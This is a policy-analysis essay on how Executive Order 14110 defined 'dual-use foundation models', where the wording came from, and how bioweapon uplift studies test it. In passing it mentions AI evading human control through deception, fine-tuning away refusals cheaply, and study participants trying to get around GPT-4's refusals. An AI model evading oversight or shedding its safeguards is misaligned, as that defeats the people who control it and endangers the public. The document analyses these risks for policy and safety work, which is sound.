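# The "dual-use foundation model" definition in US Executive Order 14110 and where its wording went

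## The 2023 order and the origins of its definition

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It filled 36 pages of the Federal Register (2023) and covered subjects including hiring, housing, health care and privacy. One of its 33 definitions created a new legal category, the "dual-use foundation model", which roughly meant a large general-purpose AI model that was good, or could easily become good, at tasks that endanger the country. Companies that built such models had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By then federal agencies had adopted the term, and members of Congress copied the definition's wording into bills.

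An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal departments and agencies. It has legal force only as far as the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. Congress usually writes key legal definitions into a statute, and an agency then refines them in regulations after public comment, which can take from six months to more than four years (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023, *Defining “Frontier AI”*). Biden's definition skipped both steps. It applied "for purposes of this order", so by itself it bound no company. The duties came from section 4.2, in which Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defense.

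Those duties were fairly light. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in the center's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) that companies had to hand over test results but did not need approval to release a model. The order did not specify what would happen if officials found a company's precautions inadequate.

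Six dates mark out the history:

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs the order. On the same day the G7 group of large democracies issues a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.
- **28 January 2024:** the order's 90-day deadline for the Commerce Department to start requiring reports.
- **26 July 2024:** the 270-day deadline for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to issue guidance on testing.
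- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes the order.
- **29 September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, a law on "frontier models", the most advanced general models, which it defines by computing power.
- **June 2026:** Executive Order 14409 creates another federal category, the "covered frontier model", set by a classified test of cyber capabilities.

### The vocabulary

The term "foundation model" came from Stanford University. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* to describe systems such as GPT-3, which a developer trains once, at great expense, and which other people then adapt to many jobs. They defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. In self-supervision, the training task comes from the data itself. For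 example, the computer hides a word in a sentence and the model learns to predict it, so nobody has to label examples by hand. People often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a short second round of training on material for one purpose. The Stanford group considered "language model" but found it too narrow. They also considered "general-purpose model", a variant of which the European Union later adopted, but thought it failed to convey that these models are unfinished.

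Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters or weights, which determine how it responds to any input. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, which is why Biden also told companies to report who possessed them and how they guarded them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce the weights. It is a rough measure of the scale of training, and developers can estimate it before they start. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries who try to make a model misbehave or give dangerous help, and they record what they get it to do. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

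The term "dual-use" is much older than AI. In export control it describes goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses, which a firm may sell freely at home but may need a license to ship abroad. Life scientists use it in a similar way for research that could cure a disease or help to spread one. Ranjit Singh's entry on the order in *Lineage Entries*, a collection on legal definitions of AI by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, gives the standard pairs: fertilizer and chemical weapons, nuclear power and bombs, tools that secure a network and tools that break into it. Singh says the order "coined" the phrase "dual-use foundation model" and narrowed the old idea. Almost any capable general model has good and bad uses, but the order's definition covered only models with a certain kind of bad use and included no test of the good ones. Singh also notes that model weights are far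 easier to copy than uranium and far harder to track, a practical difference from older controls.

### The definition in outline

Under section 3(k) of the Federal Register text, a dual-use foundation model has learned from broad data, "generally uses self-supervision", has tens of billions of parameters or more, and can be put to use in many contexts. It must also be a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, to the national economy, or to public health or safety.

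The definition gives three examples of such tasks. The first, in section 3(k)(i) (the weapons clause), is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The second is powerful offensive hacking through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The third is the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A closing sentence, the safeguards sentence, keeps a model in the category even if its developer has added protections meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

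### Where the wording came from

Much of the definition's description of the software comes from the Stanford definition, with small changes. It repeats "trained on broad data" verbatim and the phrase about self-supervision almost verbatim, including the hedge "generally". The drafters replaced the vague "at scale" with a threshold of tens of billions of parameters, which GPT-3 meets but its predecessor GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, does not. They also replaced the idea that people can adapt a foundation model to many tasks with the plainer requirement that it be applicable in many contexts. The other half of the definition covers adaptation by including models that someone could easily modify into dangerous ones.

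The Stanford report also contains the barrier metaphor, but applies it to propaganda and harassment rather than weapons. Bommasani and colleagues predicted that foundation models would "substantially decrease the costs of content creation", which would lower the barrier to entry for "malicious actors". Their example was a 2017 Russian influence operation with a budget of $12.2 million, which a model that writes fluent English could have made much cheaper. They added that such models demand less technical skill than the video-editing software then used to make convincing fakes. The idea that AI might remove the need for skill was therefore in print two years before the order, as was the word "substantially", though it described the fall in costs.

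*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) mentions weapons and non-experts together. It was written by 24 people from universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It proposes rules for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its first example is a model "allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons". It then lists mass-produced personalized disinformation, offensive cyber capabilities and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation".

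Section 3(k)'s resemblance to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues is unlikely to be a coincidence. The weapons, cyber and loss-of-control examples appear in the same order, and the one about human control has almost the same wording. The order keeps both "design" and "synthesize" in the weapons clause but omits disinformation. Its phrase about easy modification also has a precedent, as Anderljung and colleagues stated in a footnote that a foundation model counts as frontier AI if fine-tuning could make it severely dangerous in some narrow field. The term "non-experts" was therefore not the drafters' invention, although it can look like one if the order is compared only with other government texts.

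The 2023 paper, however, does not describe a model as lowering a barrier. Its weapons example is closer to a yes-or-no test of whether the model lets an untrained person make a new weapon. The paper also acknowledges that its definition is "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes". It says any binding version should rest on facts that a developer knows before training begins, and suggests a computing-power threshold of 10^26 operations as one option. Biden's order contains both the danger-based definition and the 10^26 threshold, which it uses as an interim trigger for reporting.

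The language about lowering barriers entered weapons policy through the White House. On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). In the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to red-team new models before major releases. The topics for testing include "bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as the ways systems can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The list omits nuclear weapons, and the text does not specify whose barriers fall or by how much. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market, regardless of how dangerous the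 new models are.

In the same document, the White House promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. The G7 published the resulting *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on the day Biden signed the order. The code repeats the July sentence almost whole, but adds nuclear risks and the words "including for non-state actors". Inflection, one of the seven companies, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on the July commitments. The published code cannot have been a source for the order, since both came out on the same day, but both seem to draw on the July commitments.

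The order refers to the barrier to entry twice, in the weapons clause and in section 4.2. Until NIST issues its testing guidance, section 4.2 requires companies to report the results of any red-teaming on "lowering the barrier to entry" for "non-state actors" to develop, obtain or use biological weapons. The same passage covers software vulnerabilities, influence over "real or virtual events" and self-replication, which are much the same topics as in the July commitments.

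| Text | Does a barrier to weapons fall? | For whom | Weapons | Role of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2021 | No; the barrier is to propaganda and harassment | "Malicious actors" | None | Forecast of misuse |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | No; the model "allows" the act | "A non-expert" | New biological or chemical | Example of a dangerous capability |
| White House, July 2023 | Yes | Nobody named | Biological, chemical, radiological | Topic for red-teaming |
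| G7, October 2023 | Yes | "Including for non-state actors" | All four CBRN types | Topic for testing |
| Order, section 4.2 | Yes | "Non-state actors" | Biological | Test results to report |
| Order, section 3(k)(i) | Yes, "substantially" | "Non-experts" | All four CBRN types | Part of a legal definition |

The weapons clause in the definition refers to "non-experts", while the reporting passage refers to "non-state actors". These are different groups: a terrorist cell with a trained virologist is a non-state actor with expertise, and a soldier with no scientific schooling is a non-expert who works for a state. The definition also uses "barrier of entry" where the reporting passage uses "barrier to entry". Perhaps different people drafted the two passages, though a preposition is thin evidence for that.

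The weapons clause therefore seems to combine two sources. It takes the non-expert and the verbs "design" and "synthesize" from the line of thought in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and the barrier, along with acquisition and use, from the July commitments. This is an inference from the wording, and an unpublished common source would explain the overlap just as well. The people involved moved in a small circle. Tim Fist, for instance, co-wrote the July paper with 23 others and then annotated the order for CNAS three days after Biden signed it. The four other texts contain no precedent for the safeguards sentence or for "substantially" as a measure of how far the barrier to weapons must fall.

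### The drafters' reasons

No drafter seems to have explained publicly why the definition is worded as it is. The available accounts of the drafting describe who took part. ABC News cited a White House official who said Biden was involved throughout, and an aide to Barack Obama who said the former president had consulted company leaders, advocates and academics to inform the administration's approach. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, talked about broad aims at a think-tank event recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He called the order a "light touch" and compared it with early railroad safety standards, after which trains ran faster and crashed less.

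The most specific claims concern RAND, a research organization that does a great deal of work for the US government. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz's letter is partisan, and much of it concerns alleged censorship on social media. Even if the drafting claims are accurate, they do not show that RAND wrote the definition, which is in section 3, because section 4 contains the reporting duties and the computing-power threshold.

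At the time, outside experts who had not written the order made informed guesses about the reasoning behind it. Scharre, in the CNAS notes, thought the words about easy modification were a response to cheap fine-tuning. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, but removing its refusals can cost only a few hundred. The same reasoning would also explain the safeguards sentence. Scharre called all three of the listed dangers "somewhat speculative", though he acknowledged that early signs of them had appeared. His colleague Bill Drexel linked the order's attention to biological weapons to Senate testimony in July 2023 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who warned that AI could greatly speed up work on such weapons within two or three years.

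The table above offers a plausible explanation for the word "substantially". In the July commitments, the G7 code and section 4.2, the lowering of the barrier is a topic for testers to investigate, so it needs no minimum. Section 3(k) uses the same idea to help decide which models belong to a legal category. A chemistry textbook or a search engine lowers the barrier a little, so without some word of degree, almost any model that answers science questions competently would have qualified. "Non-experts" probably has a similar explanation. An expert already has much of the knowledge that a model could supply, so the new danger would lie in the number of other people who could suddenly attempt the same thing. Both explanations are inferences, and neither shows how large a drop the drafters would have called substantial or how much training makes someone an expert. The order defines neither word.

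## The definition phrase by phrase

A model must meet five conditions to count as a dual-use foundation model under section 3(k). Four describe its training, size and range of uses, and the fifth concerns what it can do. In the Federal Register text, semicolons and a final "and" join the conditions, so a model that fails any one of them falls outside the definition, even if it is dangerous. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, restated them as a cumulative list in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, its February 2024 request for public comment. Biden had told the department to study open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download.

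The definition in section 3(k) applies to an "AI model", which section 3(c) describes as a component of an information system that turns inputs into outputs. Section 3(e) uses a wider term, "AI system", for whole products and tools. A chatbot is an AI system because it contains a model, usually along with filters and other software, but section 3(k) covers only the model. The model does not have to be released, so one that a company keeps for its own staff can qualify.

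### Training, size and range of uses

The order does not define "broad data". The phrase separates general models, which learn from large and varied collections of text or images, from specialized ones. A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably fail both this condition and the requirement to be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". Yet Tim Fist, in the CNAS notes on the order, thought narrow biological models were one of the clearer ways for someone to do great harm with AI in the near term. The drafters evidently worried about them too, because section 4.2(b) has a separate, lower computing-power threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reporting rules therefore covered some models that the definition, read literally, leaves out.

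"Generally uses self-supervision" is an odd condition because the drafters took "generally" from the Stanford definition, where it described foundation models as a class, most of which learn this way. Section 3(k) applies it to each individual model. The phrase may require a model to have learned mainly by self-supervision, or it may only describe what such models are usually like, in which case it excludes nothing. The difference hardly mattered in 2023, when the leading language models all began with self-supervised training, but it could matter for a model that learned mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good results instead of having it predict hidden text.

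Readers disagreed about the minimum set by "at least tens of billions of parameters". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Executive Order* (2023), took the plural "tens" to mean at least 20 billion. NTIA's report after the public consultation, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), gave models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of what the definition excludes, which implies a minimum of 10 billion. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore meets this threshold on NTIA's reading but not on Mowshowitz's. NTIA's reading is closer to ordinary usage, in which "tens of billions" usually means anything from 10 to 99 billion.

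Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI who liked most of the definition, would have preferred it to describe this size as typical of the category rather than required. He thought a 13-billion-parameter model might well become dangerous enough to qualify later. He also wondered how many 19-billion-parameter models developers would now build, implying that they would choose that size to avoid the definition.

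Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, has about 47 billion parameters in total and uses about 13 billion at a time. The order uses the word "contains", which suggests counting the total. NTIA called Mixtral a dual-use foundation model, but only in passing, in a discussion of file sharing, and without applying the capability test. NTIA's *Glossary* helps explain the label, because the agency used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, while acknowledging that not every foundation model has dual-use abilities.

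A developer can at least check whether a model meets a parameter floor. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats parameter count, training compute and the size of the training data as objective proxies for ability. But it notes that experts often consider training compute the best of the three, because it tracks performance most closely and is hard to manipulate. The drafters used parameter count in the definition and training compute in the reporting rules.

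The last descriptive condition, that the model be applicable "across a wide range of contexts", overlaps heavily with the condition that it be trained on broad data. In its request for comment, NTIA called this versatility the key trait of such models. "Applicable" refers to what people could use the model for, so a general model still meets the condition when a bank uses it only to sort mail.

### The capability test

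The fifth condition covers a model that "exhibits" high performance at dangerous tasks and also one that "could be easily modified to exhibit" it. A user who gets dangerous instructions out of a model with a cleverly worded request (a "jailbreak") has not modified it. The model already had the ability and can exhibit it even if its developer tried to hide it. Modification means changing the model itself. The methods NTIA lists include fine-tuning on new data, merging several models, and pruning, which removes some of the parameters.

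The order does not specify who must be able to modify the model easily. If the developer counts, nearly every capable model is easy to modify, and the word "easily" excludes very little. If only outsiders count, the phrase applies mainly to open-weight models, because outsiders have no access to a closed model's weights. Some companies do sell a service that lets customers fine-tune a closed model. Scharre's explanation, that companies' safeguards can be trained away cheaply, fits either reading. Section 4.2 also requires companies to report how they protect their weights, so the drafters probably had theft in mind as well. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could modify it as easily as an open model.

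The definition gives no scale for "high levels of performance," which could mean as good as a human specialist, better than other models, or just good enough to cause harm. The Institute for Law & AI points out that nobody can determine a model's level of performance objectively and with high certainty, unlike the size of a dataset or the number of operations in a training run. Researchers usually measure ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but good benchmarks for general models are notoriously hard to build.

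The next words are "at tasks that pose a serious risk". Grammatically, the tasks pose the risk, so the government would not have to show that a particular model had made the country less safe overall. A model excellent at attacking computer networks would qualify even if it helped defenders more. The list of interests at risk ("security, national economic security, national public health or safety") matches the one in the USA PATRIOT Act's definition of critical infrastructure, which section 3(i) of the order adopts. That law requires a "debilitating impact" on those interests, while section 3(k) requires only a "serious risk".

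The Institute for Law & AI describes the result as a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold. It says a risk element can in principle exclude models that are very capable but demonstrably harmless, though in practice risk is even harder to measure than capability. It also cites the order as an example of a definition that specifies the type of risk instead of its severity. That slightly oversimplifies the wording, since "serious" does refer to severity, though vaguely.

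The three examples follow the words "such as by", so matching one is enough, and a model could qualify without matching any. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, accepted in its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) that the examples were not comprehensive. The list still has limits, because lawyers often expect unlisted items to resemble the listed ones. A model that could crash a payment system would probably pass that test. Mass-produced disinformation, which *Frontier AI Regulation* lists and the order does not, is a harder case, but "such as by" leaves room to argue that it belongs.

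The examples also differ in how strict they are. The cyber example requires "powerful" operations, automation of both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws, and a wide range of possible targets. A model that could only find flaws would not match it. The example about human control specifies no degree, and "permitting the evasion" leaves unclear whether the model or its user does the evading. NTIA took it to mean AI systems escaping human control and in 2024 called the risk "as-yet speculative", because systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities and permissions.

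### The weapons clause word by word

The order does not give a starting point for judging whether a barrier has fallen "substantially." Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, offered one possibility in its comments to NTIA. It asked the agency to consider the "marginal risk" of open models, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models or with older tools such as search engines. This was advice about open-weight models, not an interpretation of the weapons clause, but the choice of comparison matters there too. A model that corrects a beginner's mistakes might lower the barrier a great deal compared with a search engine, but not at all compared with a rival model that already does the same.

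Older tools, such as search engines, seem the better baseline for the weapons clause. If existing AI models were the baseline, the definition would cover the first dangerous model but not an equally dangerous one released a month later, which makes little sense when the definition is based on what a model can do. But a search-engine baseline can exclude many models. SIIA, summarizing a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others, wrote that the risk from open models' biological information appeared no greater than that from an ordinary internet search.

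It is also unclear how to measure the fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has to design a weapon, get the ingredients, make it and use it, with a one-in-ten chance of success at each stage. If the stages are independent, the overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000. A model that guarantees success at the design stage raises it to 1 in 1,000. Someone could argue that this change is substantial because the attacker is ten times as likely to succeed, or that it isn't because the chance has risen by only 0.09 percentage points.

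"Non-experts" leaves unclear which expertise counts. A nuclear engineer is a layperson in virology, and so could be an expert for one part of the clause and a non-expert for another. If the word covers everyone without experience of weapons work, it includes most professional biologists, and a model that helped only them would qualify. If it covers only people with no scientific training, a model would have to provide much more help to qualify. Researchers have to choose between such groups when they recruit for uplift studies, which compare people working with an AI model to people working without it.

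On either reading, the weapons clause does not cover a model that helps only specialists, for example by showing an experienced weapons scientist how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Such a model could still meet the capability test, because the task poses a serious risk and the examples are not exhaustive.

The verbs in "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" are joined by "or", so in ordinary English help with one of them is enough. The reporting passage in section 4.2 uses "and" instead: "development, acquisition, and use". Reading the "or" literally can give strange results. A model that produced a workable nuclear bomb design for someone with no way of getting enriched uranium would have lowered the barrier to design, but the decisive obstacle would remain. An official who wanted to exclude that model could argue that design help alone did not pose a "serious risk" in that case, or that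 "the barrier of entry", in the singular, means the whole obstacle. The literal reading still seems stronger, since the drafters could easily have written "and".

The verbs also fit some weapons better than others. People synthesize chemicals and some viruses, but not nuclear bombs or radiological devices. The July 2023 company commitments included the word "development", which would have covered building one. Section 3(k) omits it, so an official would have to rely on "design" or read "acquire" broadly.

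The "barrier" could be a lack of knowledge, practical skill, money or materials. A language model mostly supplies knowledge. It can also guide someone through laboratory work, but it cannot supply a pathogen. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI* (2023), Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani argued that controlling materials might be far more feasible than controlling access to AI, and pointed out that malicious actors already know how to make anthrax. If a lack of knowledge is not stopping them, a model that explains the process does little to lower the barrier. The order deals with some materials separately, in provisions on screening purchases of synthetic DNA. This suggests that the weapons clause was mainly about knowledge and skill, although "acquire" could cover advice on evading the screening.

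Section 3 does not even define "CBRN weapons". Chlorine gas and nerve agents can both be chemical weapons, but chlorine is a common industrial chemical, while nerve agents take considerable skill to make. A model might therefore greatly help someone trying to make a nerve agent but barely help someone trying to use chlorine as a weapon. The order does not specify whether helping with one weapon in one of the four classes is enough to meet this part of the definition.

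### The safeguards sentence

The safeguards sentence covers models with "technical safeguards that attempt to prevent" misuse, so the definition depends on a model's underlying abilities, whether or not the public can use them. Without that sentence, a company could argue that a model trained to refuse weapons questions does not "exhibit" any skill at answering them.

SIIA argued for a narrower reading, in which the sentence is read together with the phrase about easy modification. A large model would then not count if its safeguards made it "extremely difficult to modify" for weapons, hacking or evading control. SIIA feared that otherwise every large foundation model would face the reporting duties and possibly export controls, which it did not think Biden had intended.

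SIIA's concern about scope is reasonable, but its reading does not fit the text well. If the sentence kept only models with weak safeguards in the category, it would add almost nothing, because "could be easily modified" already covers models whose protections are easy to remove. Lawyers usually avoid interpretations that make a sentence redundant. The word "attempt" does not support SIIA's reading either, because it covers safeguards that work as well as those that fail.

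SIIA's argument is stronger for protections that keep a model from learning dangerous material, such as removing papers on dangerous pathogens from its training data. The safeguards sentence then does not apply, because the model has no unsafe ability to block. The model would still meet the definition if someone could easily teach it the missing material, but not if that would take rare data and a lot of expert work. A company could therefore avoid the definition by building a model without the ability, but probably not by adding safeguards to a model that has it.

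### Three hypothetical models

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on general text and keeps the weights private. The model refuses every question about weapons, but the company tests a version without the refusal training and finds that it can guide a beginner through much of the work of making a nerve agent. Under the safeguards sentence, the definition covers the model despite its refusals. If the version without refusals had been useless for the task, the model would have failed the capability test and fallen outside the definition, unless retraining could easily supply the skill.

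Suppose a company publishes the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model that performs poorly on weapons tasks as released, but would become very good at them with a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning. The words "could be easily modified" bring it within the definition. Ease depends on more than the price of computing time. Anyone can train away a refusal, because the knowledge is already in the model. Adding knowledge the model lacks may require data that few people have, in which case the modification isn't easy even if the computing time costs little. The definition does not mention open weights, but publishing them makes this part of it much easier to meet. NTIA observed that someone who removes the safeguards from an open model can then share the altered copy with everyone else.

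A third developer builds an eight-billion-parameter model that is as good at weapons tasks as the 200-billion-parameter one. It is not a dual-use foundation model because it fails the size condition. The phrases "such as by" and "could be easily modified" don't change this, because they belong to the capability test, which is separate from the size condition. This is the definition's clearest gap. A developer could even make such a model by pruning a covered one to fewer than 10 billion parameters while keeping as much of the dangerous skill as possible.

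| | Large model that refuses | Open-weight model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Skill at weapons tasks | High, behind refusals | Low, but cheap to raise | High |
| Covered? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deciding words | The safeguards sentence | "Could be easily modified" | "At least tens of billions of parameters" |

The examples are easy to judge only because they assume the facts about each model's abilities, which in practice someone would first have to establish.

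### A flexible standard and a fixed number

The main argument for defining models by their abilities is that such a definition stays current longer. Vivek Chilukuri made the general point in the CNAS notes, though he was discussing the order's guiding principles, not section 3(k). He said that rules built on technical thresholds risk becoming outdated, while broad principles last longer but are ambiguous. The Institute for Law & AI adds that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, so a rule based on computing power can become less effective as developers learn to build capable models with less of it. Its paper cites US export controls on supercomputers as a warning. In the 1990s and early 2000s, these controls depended on a computer's theoretical speed. Ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually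 the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

Section 3(k) has only part of this advantage. "Serious risk" and "such as by" can cover dangers nobody had thought of in 2023, but the parameter floor is a fixed number. As training methods improve and small models become more capable, the floor excludes more of the models that the rest of the definition describes.

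One objection to the broad standard is that a developer cannot know in advance whether its model is covered. According to the Institute for Law & AI, developers generally cannot measure a model's abilities until they have trained it. But section 4.2 required reports on "ongoing or planned" training, so a company might have had to decide whether its model was dangerous before the model existed. The order's reference to companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models reduces this problem a little, but almost any large general model is potentially one. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, found "some ambiguity" in how the government would decide what qualified and advised companies to ask for guidance. The Institute for Law & AI warns that unclear rules lead some companies to do more than they need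 to, at some expense, and others to break the law without realizing it.

This problem continued after Biden's order. Vinh Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in its *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that defining a "covered frontier model" was the hardest provision of the 2026 order to carry out.

Not all businesses wanted a different definition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) saw the order's definition as a useful limit on what the government could regulate. It told NTIA that keeping the definition was "critically important" because changes could burden researchers and developers whose work did not reach the level it set.

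The usual reply to the complaint about uncertainty is that the order paired the standard with a numerical test. Biden told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and the computing-power threshold applied until it did. The Institute for Law & AI calls the threshold a "placeholder" and considers it the only test a general-purpose model had to meet for reporting purposes. If so, a company could work out its obligations before training by estimating how many operations the training would take, without deciding what "substantially" meant. The number was clearer than the standard but not necessarily a better way to identify dangerous models. Narayanan and colleagues doubted that a compute threshold or any other criterion fixed in advance could predict the risk of an individual model. They also noted that someone could cheaply fine-tune an open model into something very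 different without having to register it.

Covington and SIIA both treated the definition and the threshold as separate requirements. Covington described the reporting duties as applying to models that posed a "serious risk" and also met the technical conditions. If they were right, the uncertainty remained, because a company above the threshold could still argue that its model was not dangerous enough to count. The wording of section 4.2(b) favors the Institute for Law & AI's view that the number replaced the standard, since the interim rule covers "any model" above the threshold. The biological threshold also supports that view, because it would have had very little effect if a model also had to meet section 3(k). A model trained mainly on genetic sequences would usually fail that section's conditions on broad data and range of uses. Other parts of the order, including the study of open-weight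 models and NIST's testing guidance, used the term without a number, so agencies had only section 3(k) to go by.

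## Testing whether a model helps non-experts obtain weapons

The weapons clause concerns what non-experts can do with a model, so testing for it means measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model. The most direct experiment would have untrained people try to build a weapon, half of them with the model's help, and count how many in each group succeed. Nobody can responsibly run that experiment, so researchers use less direct tests. They give exam questions to the model alone, ask experts to probe it, or run controlled trials in which only some participants can use AI. In a review of research on AI and biological risk, Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues argue that assessing that risk with confidence requires both a sound account of how a model could increase the danger and a robust way to test that account.

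### What each kind of test can measure

Knowledge tests are the cheapest to run. The best-known one in biology is the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which require images. Test-takers must pick out every correct statement from a list, so guessing rarely works and even specialists score poorly. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

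A high score is good evidence of the definition's "high levels of performance" and some evidence that a model could help with "design". But it provides little evidence about "non-experts", because none take part in the test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write such questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

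In expert red-teaming, specialists work with a model and judge how much it helps. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant no useful information beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 meant rare insights of the kind only a world-leading expert could offer. The biology experts' median score was 2, which meant help that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields.

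Because the scale starts from what a web search can provide, these ratings are relevant to "lowering" as well as "design". They are a poor guide to how much the model would help "non-experts", though. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model presented optimistic plans and sometimes guessed at figures, and that people who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors. A novice might therefore get much less out of the same model than the experts did.

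A controlled trial can measure "lowering" and "non-experts" together. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. Both groups can usually use the internet, so the comparison shows what AI adds to older tools. The tasks are written plans or harmless laboratory exercises, so even a clear result covers only part of what it takes to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" a weapon.

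### Evidence from the order's lifetime

Two studies appeared in January 2024, three months after Biden signed the order. One of them, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), describes a red-team exercise at RAND. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that 15 groups of three people played attackers, each planning one of four harmful outcomes. All the groups could use the internet, and for each scenario two groups also had a chatbot.

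RAND concluded that the language models then available "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. According to the news site DailyAI, the plans made with a chatbot were slightly less viable than the others, and no group produced a workable one. RAND also stated more broadly that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might go too far, because the exercise tested only planning. The exercise also had so few groups per scenario that one unusually capable group could change the comparison.

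The other study was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a randomized trial of GPT-4 with 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, some people had only the internet and others also had GPT-4. They answered written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. Experts scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which had involved GPT-4.

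With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although it noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone. OpenAI described the result as at most a mild uplift.

The trial did not test the combination that best fits the weapons clause, a non-expert using a model that does not refuse. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, but gave the students the ordinary version, and the students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals. Under the safeguards sentence, a model is judged by what it could do without those refusals. The students were also not typical beginners. Their median age was 25, and they were more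 experienced than OpenAI had expected.

OpenAI also struggled to decide how much help counts as "substantially" more. It treated a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning, and more people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every question, but again the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. Much of the dangerous information was already easy to find online, and OpenAI thought a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to be the obstacle.

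Safety concerns also limited the size of the trial. Each such study exposes more people to information about biological threats, so OpenAI kept the number of participants low. With 100 people, the trial could detect only very large effects. OpenAI warned that the usual statistical standards are poorly suited to this subject because they mainly guard against false alarms, when missing a real danger may be the worse mistake.

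On this evidence, nobody could have shown in early 2024 whether GPT-4 met the weapons clause. Later that year, researchers turned to practical work. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) described an evaluation, under way at Los Alamos National Laboratory since July, of how well GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks.

### The company decisions of 2025

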